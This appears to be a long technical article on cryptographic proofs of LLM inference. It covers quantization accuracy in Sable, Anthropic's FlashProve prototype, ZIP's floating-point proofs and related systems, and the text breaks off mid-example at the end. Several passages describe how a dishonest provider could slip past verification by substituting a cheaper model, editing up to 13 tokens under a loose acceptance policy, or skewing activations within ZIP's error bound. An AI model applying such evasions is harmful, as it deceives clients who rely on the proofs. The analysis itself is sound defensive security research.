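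Keys are hard to round because a few of their entries can be far larger than the rest. In some layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest key entries are more than 250 times the median, according to *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026). *VecInfer* (2025) reports that keys remain more sensitive to rounding than values even after a transformation that suppresses such outliers. Sable also fixes the scales of queries, keys and values in advance, whereas it fits the scales of most other activations to the current row.

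On Qwen3-32B, the input of the down projection matters most for accuracy. It is the output of SwiGLU, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) identifies the same input as the main source of activation error in models trained with 4-bit weights and activations, because the multiplication amplifies outliers. A row scale helps less here, since one very large entry makes the unit too coarse for the others in its row.

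The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B are much less reliable. The gap was only 2.0% on the 24 stretches of text used for this test, so small fluctuations become large percentages of it. The 95% interval for the share removed by 12-bit queries and keys runs from 119% to 186%. Making every step precise removed 45% of the gap, less than the queries and keys did alone, so the shares of separate steps cannot be added together.

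### What the extra bits would cost

None of these variants can be proved as it stands. With 12-bit queries and keys, scores can reach 2^30, but Sable's exponential table has only 2^23 rows. A provable version would have to round each score before the lookup, which adds committed values and lookups for every pair of tokens. Solberg estimates that proofs for Qwen2.5-32B would take 1.30 times as long for 4,096 tokens (about 120 seconds instead of 92.5) and 1.68 times as long for 16,384 tokens (about 670 seconds instead of 398). These ratios are rough because they are based on operation counts, a method that underestimated actual proving times by factors of 1.6 to 2.5.

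Raising the softmax weights to 16 bits would multiply the time by an estimated 1.15 and 1.35 for the same two lengths, without improving accuracy.

A ninth bit for the input of the down projection fits Sable's existing constraints on Qwen3-32B, because the sums stay below p. It removed 46% of the gap, which is most of what leaving the input unrounded removes. Solberg has not adopted it because GSM8K scores fell in a test on the earlier calibration. That test cut answers off at 256 tokens, and it was not possible to separate the drop from the change in answering style.

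The proving time added by an extra bit therefore depends on whether the bit pushes a value past some limit, which is consistent with the nearly constant GPT-2 proving times that Yoon and colleagues reported.

### Tables that ruin a model

Yoon and colleagues concluded that a single kind of lookup table can destroy the output of several large models. This seems to contradict Solberg's experiments, in which lookup tables appeared harmless.

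The tests covered nine models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and simulated the integer arithmetic. The simulation rounds each weight matrix and activation to the integers that a circuit would use, converts them back to floating-point numbers, and continues the computation in standard software. On nine matrix products from GPT-2 Small, the simulated results in BF16 differed from true integer arithmetic by about 0.2%. Rounding itself changed the products by 68% with 8-bit weights and activations, 1.2% with 12 bits and 0.07% with 16 bits. At 16 bits, the simulation therefore adds more error than the rounding does, though both errors are small. Attention scores, the weighted sums of values and the selection of experts stay in floating point, so the tests may understate the loss in a complete integer model.

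Yoon and colleagues approximated the nonlinear functions with lookup tables of 2^8, 2^12, 2^16 or 2^24 rows, spaced evenly over the input range, and used the row nearest each input. They generally took the ranges from a few sample texts. The next table shows the factor by which perplexity on WikiText-2 increased relative to the same model with 16-bit weights and activations but exact nonlinear functions.

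| Functions read from tables | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with 2^16 rows | 1,127 | 1,497 | 32 | 131 |
| Only SiLU, with 2^16 rows | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.004 |
| Only the softmax exponential, with 2^16 rows | 1.000 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| Only the inverse square root in normalisation, with 2^16 rows | 1,127 | 1,528 | 33 | 1.04 |
| All, but with 2^24 rows for normalisation | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

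The inverse square root causes almost all of the accuracy loss in the first three models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a second set of normalisation tables, for queries and keys, and its loss comes from the two sets acting together. Each set causes little loss alone (factors of 1.04 and 1.0008). With all the tables in use, making either set exact reduces the factor from 131 to 1.04 or less, while making any other function exact leaves it above 125.

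At one normalisation step in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs (the mean squares of the vectors) ranged from 0 to 65,461. In a lookup table with 65,536 rows, neighbouring entries are about 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs were closest to the row for zero. Inputs of 0.01 and 0.25 should give 10 and 2, but the table returned the same number for both. With 2^24 rows, the spacing is 0.0039, and none of the sampled inputs mapped to the row for zero.

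Such wide ranges come from a few extreme vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B becomes far larger than the others at layer 7 and stays large because each later layer adds its output to that vector. The table has to cover this vector and thousands of ordinary ones. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest activation grows with model size in most families, including Qwen2.5.

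This helps explain why tables of 2^16 rows did not harm Qwen2.5-3B or the GPT-2 models but ruined Qwen2.5-7B. Size is only a rough guide, though. Qwen2.5-14B lost less accuracy than the 7B model, and the perplexity of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama tripled. Results from small models are therefore weak evidence about large ones. This applies to NanoZK's tiny errors, which were measured with an inverse-square-root table that ends at 64, and to the GPT-2 results in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). DeepProve is also the proof system on which Yoon and colleagues timed their integer models.

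### Why Sable's normalisation table works

The two studies agree on softmax and SiLU, whose tables cause almost no loss in either. They differ on normalisation because Sable's table covers only part of the full range. Scaling each vector to 8 bits brings very large and ordinary vectors to a similar size, and the circuit then shifts each sum of squares into the table's range of 2^14 to 2^16 − 1. The table has 49,152 rows, fewer than the one that failed in Qwen2.5-7B, but neighbouring inputs differ by at most 1/16,384 of their value, so the lookup is about equally precise for small and large vectors.

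Solberg did not test an exact inverse square root in the main normalisation steps, but the overall results limit how much the table could reduce accuracy. Both studies include Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose perplexity rose by 1.9% in Sable, with every integer step included, and 131-fold with the evenly spaced tables.

Shifting the input also avoids the extra memory and proving time of a longer table. A table of 2^24 rows takes 64 MiB instead of 256 KiB. In GPT-2 Small, enlarging only the GELU tables to this length raised the proving time from 103 to 248 seconds. Yoon and colleagues recommend tables of this length only for normalisation, but did not time a proof that uses them there.

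The studies also seem to disagree about 8-bit activations. Yoon and colleagues found that 8-bit weights raised perplexity by at most about 20% when activations had 16 bits. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations, perplexity grew more than tenfold in most models, and most models needed 12-bit or 14-bit activations to come close to the original. Sable, however, uses 8 bits for both weights and matrix inputs and loses at most 8.3%.

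How the scales are set probably explains most of this difference. Yoon and colleagues gave each activation tensor one scale, fixed in advance from sample texts, so a single extreme token determines the unit for all the others. When they computed a scale for each token at run time, the 12-bit Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, fell from 17.30 to 9.13, compared with 9.12 for the original model. They did not try this at 8 bits, but *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) did, with a baseline model and a modified one. Per-token scales preserved both models' performance on retrieval tasks, while a fixed scale per tensor reduced the baseline's accuracy to almost zero.

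Sable computes the scales for most of its matrix inputs at run time. It also multiplies the vectors between layers by a random rotation to spread an outlier in one entry over all the entries, and it undoes the rotation in the weights.

Finer scales can reduce the loss further. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) describes an integer-only Llama-3.1-8B whose perplexity is 0.5% above that of its 16-bit original. The model divides each row of a matrix product into groups with separate scales and uses 16-bit inputs for softmax and normalisation. It was built for speed and comes with no proof. Sable adds up a whole row of products before applying a scale, so giving each group its own scale would require a partial sum for each group, with more values to commit and check.

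## FlashProve and replies generated in floating point

A provider could try to serve the floating-point model and prove the integer one, hoping that both choose the same tokens. FlashProve, an open-source prototype, offers direct evidence of how often that works. The Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the proof-system developer StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such proofs would expose a secretly substituted model or an attacker who tampers with the tokens.

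### An integer version of Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Meta. The model has 400.7 billion parameters, but each token uses only 16.15 billion of them, or 4%. The weights came from a third party's 4-bit release, so the proofs apply to that compressed version, not the 16-bit model that Meta trained. The compressed model takes up about 200 GB and the prover's GPU has only 80 GB of memory, so the prover keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and streams them through the GPU in layer-sized segments.

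Solberg, comparing FlashProve with Sable, notes that FlashProve replaces the model with an integer function that uses lookup tables for its nonlinear steps. FlashProve works in the 64-bit Goldilocks field, whose prime is 2^64 − 2^32 + 1. This field is larger than Sable's, and many values that are awkward to handle in Sable fit in it easily. For example, the 40-bit products in Sable's softmax would need no splitting, and a sum of 2^15 products of 16-bit integers stays below 2^46. Rounded quotients still need a bound, as they do in zkLLM.

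Unlike Sable's proofs, FlashProve's are zero-knowledge and hide the weights, but not the architecture. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, because each proof discloses a little about the committed data. FlashProve mixes randomness into its commitment to prevent this, but the randomness can hide only a limited number of disclosures. One commitment can therefore be used for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, before the provider has to make a new one.

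The proof hides the weights mathematically, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about them. The prototype does not address that risk.

### One token per proof

By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token. The prover runs the integer model on a window of up to 1,024 tokens and proves that a particular token scores highest as the next token. The text in the window is an input to the proven statement, and the proof does not establish who wrote it.

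If a cheaper model writes the first 99 tokens of a reply and the committed model adds only the 100th, a proof of the 100th token is still valid. A provider that knows in advance which token the proof will cover could exploit this, so the client should choose the position only after receiving the reply.

Even then, a single check is weak evidence. If the substitute model chooses the same token as the committed model at 80% of positions, a check at a random position has a 20% chance of exposing it. Twenty independent checks would have an almost 99% chance of exposing it, but each would need its own proof.

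FlashProve can also check every token of a reply at once. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that this made no measurable difference to proving speed in tests. That is plausible, because the proof already covers nearly all of the computation at every position in the window, so each additional token requires only its logits and a check on them.

The client also needs a trustworthy source for the commitment. If it accepts any commitment the provider sends with the reply, the provider can commit to the cheap model and produce valid proofs for it. Ticong therefore advises clients to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity.

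### Speed and size

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements, taken on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores.

| Quantity | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Verification on 24 processor threads | about 17 seconds |
| Verification on one thread | about 21 seconds |
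| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes |
| Commitment that each client downloads | 6.5 MB |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | about 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The proving speed is the throughput for batches of 24 windows. A full batch contains 24,576 tokens and takes about 220 seconds to prove, so a client may wait almost four minutes for a proof. At this speed, one GPU would need nearly five years to use up a commitment. A service with 1,000 such GPUs would use one up in less than two days, and every client would then need a new 6.5 MB file.

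The comparison with vLLM covers only prompt processing. vLLM ran the model in FP8 on eight H100s, and the ratios compare GPU time for the same number of tokens. Generating a reply takes longer per token than processing a prompt, because the GPU handles all of the prompt's tokens in parallel. The overhead relative to a whole request would therefore be smaller, especially for long replies.

Measured similarly, Sable's overhead is larger. On Qwen2.5-32B, its prover takes 63 seconds per text of 4,096 tokens when it proves four texts together and 93 seconds when it proves one alone. An FP8 engine on the same GPU processes a prompt of that length in 0.46 seconds, so proving takes about 140 to 200 times as long. Much of FlashProve's advantage comes from its mixture-of-experts model, which uses few of its parameters for each token. Per active parameter and token, FlashProve takes about 0.56 picoseconds,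 within the range of 0.48 to 0.75 that Solberg measured for Sable on a dense model. The GPUs and text lengths differ in these measurements, and FlashProve's figure includes the work of hiding the weights.

According to Infobae, Anthropic's technical report cites 14.3 hours for VerInf, an earlier proof system, to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. At its throughput on the same model, FlashProve would prove that many in about 9 seconds. The report also cites Attestable, a company that claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code.

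### What Anthropic proved in Lean

Anthropic used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier, and soundness means a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

FlashProve has two verifiers. One is written in Lean, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow and serves as a reference. The other is a fast C++ verifier for everyday use, which has no such guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof, but a bug the tests missed could still make the C++ verifier accept a false statement. A client with an important dispute could run the Lean verifier instead.

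The prover, written in C++ and CUDA (NVIDIA's language for GPU programs), has also only been tested. A mistake in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, so it does not affect soundness. But it could prevent an honest provider from producing a proof. It could also expose the weights, because the zero-knowledge property depends on the prover generating and using its random values correctly.

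Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to read the definitions to see whether they express the intended claim. Anthropic provides an interactive visualiser for this.

None of these proofs bears on how closely the integer function imitates Llama 4 Maverick. That is a question for measurement.

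### None of 192 replies matched

Anthropic compared the integer model with the 16-bit original on two sets of text from WikiText-2. The highest-scoring token differed at 6.8% of positions on one set and 9.4% on the other. Some of this difference probably comes from the 4-bit weights rather than the integer arithmetic, so a floating-point engine with the same 4-bit weights might agree with the integer model more often.

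A second test used 192 stored replies that a conventional floating-point engine had generated. Without producing a full cryptographic proof, the researchers checked whether the integer model also gave its highest score to every token in each reply. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched at every position.

The disagreement rates on WikiText-2 make this result unsurprising. If the two models differ at a share d of positions, and the differences are independent, the probability that a reply of n tokens matches throughout is

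(1 − d)^n

For 100 tokens at 6.8% disagreement, this is 0.932^100, or about 0.00087. Fewer than one reply in a thousand would match.

| Length of reply | Chance of a full match at 6.8% disagreement | Chance at 9.4% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| 10 tokens | 49% | 37% |
| 20 tokens | 24% | 14% |
| 50 tokens | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 tokens | 0.09% | 0.005% |

Among 192 replies of 100 tokens each, the expected number of full matches is 0.17 at the lower rate and 0.01 at the higher one, so zero is by far the most likely result.

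In this calculation, a mismatch at one position does not cause mismatches at later ones. The integer model checks a reply by running on the stored text, so its input at each position consists of tokens that the floating-point engine generated. If the integer model had generated its own reply, one different token could have changed the rest of the text.

Independence is still a rough assumption, because disagreements occur mostly where two tokens are nearly tied, and such positions are more common in some replies than in others. Suppose the disagreement rate is 1% in half of the replies and 12.6% in the other half. The average is still 6.8%, but about 18% of 100-token replies would match throughout, almost all from the first half. With 192 replies of that length, about 35 would match fully, so the actual result is evidence against such a favourable pattern.

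The disagreement rate may also differ for generated replies, because WikiText-2 consists of articles written by people. A model tends to be more certain about text it generated by greedy decoding, which should reduce near ties. But even at a disagreement rate of 1%, a 500-token reply has only a 0.7% chance of matching throughout. Random sampling would cause further mismatches.

Exact matching also fails between floating-point versions of the same model. In Solberg's tests, the FP8 and BF16 versions of Qwen2.5-32B differed at 4.5% of positions, so a 100-token reply would have about a 1% chance of matching throughout. A failed match therefore shows that the provider did not run exactly the committed function, but it is not evidence that the provider substituted another model.

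FlashProve's default check can miss this incompatibility because a floating-point reply would pass at more than 90% of positions. A client who checked one random token in each of 100 honest replies would see about 7 failures at the lower disagreement rate. The cheap model that agrees with the committed one at 80% of positions would produce about 20. The client could tell the two apart only by comparing failure rates, because a single failure would not prove that the provider had cheated.

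If a provider's weights are secret, failed proofs also leak information. Song points out that whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden activations, since the floating-point and integer models diverge only where those activations bring two tokens' scores close together. If honest requests fail at any rate above zero, someone who sends enough of them can learn something from the pattern of failures. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because the information comes from the provider's failure to produce a proof.

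### The looser acceptance policy

FlashProve has an optional policy that can accept a stored reply even if some tokens are not the integer model's top choice. The policy checks every token and allows some departures within user-configured limits. It loosens only the condition for accepting the reply, and the integer model's logits are still computed exactly.

The guarantee depends on those limits. A simple rule, used here only as an illustration, would count the tokens that differ from the integer model's top choice. At 6.8% disagreement, an honest 100-token reply has 6.8 such tokens on average, but some have more. If mismatches are independent, the rule would have to allow up to 13 to accept 99% of honest replies, or up to 17 at 9.4% disagreement.

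This allowance also permits deliberate changes. A dishonest provider could generate the reply with the integer model, which causes no accidental mismatches, and then replace up to 13 tokens of its choice. Changing one or two tokens is enough to remove a "not" or alter a dosage.

A stricter rule could also limit how far each token's logit may lie below the highest. This is similar to the scores in Token-DiFR, except that the client would not need the weights. The rule would reject a "not" to which the model gave a very low probability, but it would still let a provider choose between plausible alternatives. With a wider limit, the policy could accept a reply written by another model or a person, provided each token's logit under the committed model stayed within the limit. Ticong therefore notes that acceptance under this policy does not establish how the text was generated.

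### What the provider would have to serve

Exact proofs succeed every time only if the provider sends the client the integer model's own output. With FlashProve, this means greedy decoding from the committed 4-bit weights, in a context of at most 1,024 tokens, which many ordinary conversations exceed. Ticong found no announced plans to use FlashProve in Anthropic's commercial services, and the FlashProve repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

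Solberg's work on Sable gives an idea of the overhead of serving an integer model, excluding proof generation. Solberg wrote an engine that computes Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B bit for bit and compared it with FP8 and BF16 versions in SGLang on the same GPU. Each request had a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply.

| Engine | Tokens per second, 1 request | Tokens per second, 32 requests | Wait for first token, 1 request | Wait for first token, 32 requests |
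|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer model | 27.5 | 428.5 | 1.24 s | 38.8 s |
| FP8 | 25.3 | 542.0 | 0.46 s | 14.6 s |
| BF16 | 21.0 | 269.7 | 0.72 s | 23.2 s |

With a single request, the engine spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so the integer model, which uses 8 bits per weight, is about as fast as FP8 and 30% faster than BF16. With 32 requests, the integer model generates tokens at 79% of the FP8 rate. BF16 is slow in this test partly because its larger weights left room for only about 19 requests at a time.

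The integer model compares worst with FP8 in processing prompts, which takes 2.7 times as long. Solberg attributes this to the exact integer attention and to an engine that processes only two prompts at a time. The integer engine's total output with 32 requests, counting prompt processing, is 58% of the FP8 engine's.

Ordinary hardware can serve an integer model, even using floating point for some of the arithmetic. Solberg's engine computes attention with the GPU's floating-point units, multiplying small integers in a 16-bit format and adding the products in a 32-bit one. As long as every partial sum stays below 2^24, a 32-bit float holds it exactly, so the order of addition does not affect the result. Sable's attention scores reach at most a quarter of that limit.

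A provider could also use its fast floating-point engine to draft a run of tokens. The integer model would then check them in one pass and replace the first token that differs from its own output. LLM-42 uses this kind of rollback to make floating-point output deterministic. At a 6.8% disagreement rate, the integer model would correct about one token in every 15, and the finished reply would be exactly what it generates on its own. Nobody has tested this arrangement with FlashProve, and every request would require running a second model.

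## Floating-point arithmetic inside the proof

A provider that could prove the floating-point computation it already runs would not need to serve an integer model. This is possible in principle because the IEEE 754 standard, which processors follow for ordinary floating-point arithmetic, defines exactly one correct result for every addition, multiplication, division and square root. A circuit can therefore check each operation bit for bit, but the size of the circuit makes this difficult.

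### One addition, step by step

The 8-bit format E4M3 is small enough to work through by hand. It has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. An implicit 1 followed by the fraction bits forms the significand, an integer M from 8 to 15. A positive number with exponent field E has the value M × 2^(E − 10), so 13 has M = 13 and E = 10, and 2.75 has M = 11 and E = 8.

The exact sum of these two numbers is 15.75, but the format has no number between 15 and 16. The table shows one simple way for a circuit to check the rounded result, assuming that both numbers are positive and that earlier steps have bounded their fields.

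| Step | In the example | Range checks | Yes-or-no bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each number into its fields | (13, 10) and (11, 8) | 0 | 0 |
| Find the larger exponent and the gap d | d = 10 − 8 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Align the significands and add | 2² × 13 + 11 = 63 quarters | 0 | 0 |
| Renormalise to four bits | 63 = 2² × 15 + 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Round to nearest, ties to even | 15 becomes 16 | 1 | 1 |
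| Renormalise after rounding | 16 becomes 8, and E becomes 11 | 2 | 1 |

The result is 8 × 2^1, or 16. To renormalise, the prover supplies k, the number of bits to drop, and the circuit checks that the quotient has four bits and that the remainder is below 2^k. One of the yes-or-no bits records whether the quotient is odd, which the circuit needs for ties. The circuit rounds up exactly when twice the remainder, plus 1 if the quotient is odd, exceeds 2^k. In the example, the remainder is 3 and the quotient is odd, so the circuit compares 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 with 4 and rounds up. The sum 12 + 2.5 gives 58 = 2² × 14 + 2, a tie with an even quotient. Twice the remainder is 4, which does not exceed 2², so the result stays at 14.

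This addition takes seven range checks and four yes-or-no bits, although a more efficient circuit could merge some of them. In fixed-point form, with a unit of one quarter, the same addition is 52 + 11 = 63. It takes one field addition and no range check, provided the designer knows the total cannot wrap around.

A complete circuit must also handle cases the table doesn't show. If the signs differ, leading digits can cancel. For example, 13 − 12 leaves a significand of 1, which the circuit must shift left by three places. Zeros, infinities, invalid results and subnormals (numbers too small for the implicit leading 1) all need their own rules. In 32-bit floats, the exponents can be so far apart that the smaller number has no effect, and the circuit must treat this as a separate case. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites circuits with 2,456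 Boolean gates for a single-precision addition and 8,854 for a multiplication. For 64-bit double precision, the counts are 15,637 and 44,899.

A lookup table can replace the whole procedure for a very small format. E4M3 has 256 bit patterns, so a table of 65,536 rows covers every possible addition. The table would need 4.3 billion rows for BF16 and 2^64 rows for 32-bit floats. GPUs usually add products in 32-bit floats even when the inputs have only 8 or 16 bits, so the E4M3 table is little help with matrix products.

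Floating-point rounding also adds many checks to matrix products. The sumcheck protocol proves an integer matrix product efficiently because nothing is rounded until the end of each sum. If the circuit has to round after every addition, the prover must commit to every intermediate total. Multiplying a vector of 5,120 numbers by a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix takes 5,120 roundings in a system like Sable, one per output, but about 26 million if the circuit rounds after every addition. The large gap that Yoon and colleagues estimated between floating-point and integer proofs is therefore plausible. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) already gave the overhead of emulating floats as its reason for using fixed-point numbers.

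### How ZIP handles activation functions

Riasi and colleagues built ZIP for a company that keeps its weights secret and computes in double precision. They estimate that a direct circuit for one GELU in this format has 6.8 million constraints (equations). ZIP needs 5,830 because it doesn't reproduce the steps of the GELU computation.

The prover evaluates GELU outside the circuit with ordinary double-precision software and passes the result, y, to the next layer. Inside the circuit, it evaluates a polynomial that approximates GELU near the given input, using floating-point additions and multiplications. If the polynomial's value is f, the circuit then checks that

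|y − f| ≤ δ|f|

where δ is a published bound on the relative error. To avoid absolute values, it checks instead that (δf + y − f)(δf − y + f) is not negative, which requires only a look at the sign of the product and whether it is zero.

One polynomial cannot fit the whole curve, so ZIP divides the input range into intervals, each with its own polynomial. The public table for GELU has 70 coefficients, and those for SELU and ELU, two other activation functions, have 35 and 36. The same method works for the exponential in softmax and the inverse square root in normalisation. ZIP uses the approximation only to check the model's computation, so an honest prover loses no accuracy.

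### What the error bound leaves open

For GELU, ZIP sets δ to 0.09, or 9%. Suppose the input is 1 and the polynomial gives the true value, 0.8413. The circuit then accepts any y from about 0.766 to 0.917. This interval contains roughly 1.4 × 10^15 double-precision numbers, and only one of them is the result the honest software computed. The bounds are tighter for the exponential and inverse square root (0.9%) and for SELU and ELU (0.09%), but they still accept very many values.

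ZIP therefore proves that each activation lies near a public curve, not that it equals the double-precision result. Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious prover can deviate within the bound, and that the client cannot notice because the activations are secret. Yet they state in their security theorem that an incorrect final output cannot pass, and in the proof they treat the error check as if it forced the correct activation. The theorem holds only if "correct" includes every computation whose activations stay within δ.

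A dishonest prover could use this freedom to change the output far more than rounding errors would. Rounding errors partly cancel, but a prover could raise some activations by 9% and lower others, choosing each change to favour a particular answer. The experiments measure honest runs, so they do not show how far a prover could move the output this way.

Bit-for-bit equality would also require a fixed public algorithm or table for GELU, because IEEE 754 does not specify the last digits of functions such as tanh.

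### Safeguards on the polynomial table

ZIP builds on Caulk, a lookup argument that shows that each of the prover's secret values occurs in a public table. If the table holds polynomials, the prover could still mix coefficients from different ones. Suppose the table contains 1 + 2x for one interval and 5 + 7x for the next, stored as the list 1, 2, 5, 7. A prover could use 1 + 7x, which belongs to neither interval, and the lookups for 1 and 7 would both pass.

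In ZIP, the prover marks each coefficient's position in the table with a list of zeros and a single 1. Additional equations require each marked position to immediately follow the previous one, and all of them to lie within the block of one polynomial. The marks stay secret, so the client doesn't learn which interval contained the input.

The ends of the intervals need similar protection. If the table of ends contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, a prover could pair 0 with 3, unless prevented, and claim an interval that covers almost any input. ZIP requires the two ends to be neighbours in the table. It then checks that the input lies between them by testing that the input minus the lower end, and the upper end minus the input, are both non-negative.

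The published equations treat the two tables separately. A complete circuit must also check that the chosen interval and the chosen polynomial occupy the same position in their tables. Without that check, a prover could show that an input lies in the first interval and then evaluate the polynomial for the second.

### Results on small models

Riasi and colleagues tested ZIP on two complete models, using a server with a 48-core processor and no GPU.

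| Model | Task | Parameters | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 14 to 21 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| mini-BERT | Classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) | 11 million | 37 hours | 51 minutes |

The LeNet-5 range covers versions with GELU, SELU and ELU. These times use a faster check for the linear layers that allows a small relative error. With full numerical precision, proving takes 40 to 47 minutes.

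On mini-BERT, the linear layers account for 34.5 of the 37 hours, and GELU for 2.4. ZIP takes the linear layers from an earlier system for floating-point proofs, so its own contribution leaves the slowest part of the transformer unchanged. The part it improves is still slower than fixed-point methods, with one GELU taking 240 milliseconds to prove, compared with 0.38 and 0.025 milliseconds in two systems that Riasi and colleagues cite. GPT-2 Small applies GELU 36,864 times per token, which would take about two and a half hours to prove at ZIP's rate.

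Riasi and colleagues describe the code as an unoptimised prototype. They project from other systems' speedups that distributed proving and special hardware would bring the time down to seconds.

The accuracy tests seem to strongly favor floating point, but one of them relies on a weak fixed-point comparison. Mini-BERT classified 85.65% of the reviews correctly in double precision and 77.14% in fixed point. In a third test, a network of about 250,000 parameters estimated people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace collection. Its average error was 6.16 years in double precision, but the fixed-point version did not converge, so it is a poor basis for comparison. By contrast, with carefully chosen scales, Solberg's integer models lost at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU with 8-bit weights and matrix inputs.

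ZIP keeps its polynomials out of the computation because using them there can increase the model's error. When they replaced ELU in the same network, the average error rose by 2 to 5%, even with a bound of only 0.09%.

### Floating-point curves and integer matrix products

Matrix products are the hard part, so a designer can leave them in integers and use floating point for the rest. The start-up Attestable reports such a system. According to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, and two of them had worked at the proof-system developer StarkWare.

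noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the company's technical post from August 2026. According to the post, the system proves all nonlinear operations in floating point but converts matrix products to 8-bit integers, with scales computed at run time. Attestable calls this conversion temporary. The post also says that "almost all" operations use floating point, which is hard to reconcile with integer matrix products, the bulk of a transformer's arithmetic.

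The tests used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on one H100 GPU. Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, the longest it supports, and 77 for four sequences of 4,000 tokens. Proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a CPU verifies them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. The company labels these figures alpha results.

The throughput works out to about 0.42 to 0.61 picoseconds per parameter per token, close to Solberg's figures for Sable on a different GPU. If the figures are right, a proof with floating-point curves need not be much slower than an all-integer one. That would fit the structure of a transformer, which has far more multiplications than nonlinear operations.

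Outsiders can't check the claim yet. As noze notes, the post doesn't name the proof system or give its field, its soundness analysis, the prover's memory use or the total proving time. On 12 August 2026, there was no public code for repeating the tests. Without a circuit description, readers also can't tell whether the floating-point steps are exact or, as in ZIP, only within an error bound.

Even with an exact hybrid proof, the provider would have to serve the hybrid model, because converting the matrix products to 8 bits changes the logits.

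### A proposed virtual machine for training

A zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, so designers don't have to write a new circuit for every computation. Heavy arithmetic is slow on these machines unless they have precompiles, which are dedicated circuits for operations the program uses often. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a machine with precompiles for BF16 and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

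They want to let an auditor check how a company trained a model. They accept the gap between the integer model and the GPU's computation for inference, but not for training, where the auditor wants evidence that particular GPU operations took place.

The design proves only a sample of the operations. During training, the company publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer at each step. If the auditor challenges a step, the company reruns it on its GPUs and gives the intermediate values to the virtual machine. The machine checks them against the hashes and recomputes a random sample of them. Recomputing one entry of a matrix product, for example, requires one row, one column and a chain of BF16 multiplications and additions. Activation functions are easier, because a BF16 number has only 65,536 possible bit patterns, so a table can list the GPU's exact output for each.

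Sampling makes floating-point circuits practical but weakens the guarantee. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one wrong entry. If one entry in a million is wrong, the chance is only 0.01%. Sampling may therefore be enough to expose a training run that never happened, but not a single altered value that changes one token of a reply.

The virtual machine is still a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe its performance targets as unmeasured, list 13 open problems, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Their overhead figures are for training. Deterministic kernels slowed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.6 to 8.2% on eight H100 GPUs, and a program that computes the hashes added 1.6 to 3.3%. Determinism becomes much harder when several GPUs share one layer. With existing software, fixing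 how they add their partial results reduces communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%, so the researchers propose a new kernel.

### The kernel becomes part of the function

A circuit for IEEE 754 arithmetic is not enough to reproduce a GPU's matrix product. The standard defines the result of each addition but not the order of additions in a long sum, which depends on the kernel. GPU matrix units also depart from the standard. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) report in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that even a single matrix instruction gives different results on different GPU generations. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2026) covers three generations of AMD hardware.

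*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that sums four products: 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The exact total is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, while an L40S returns 0.

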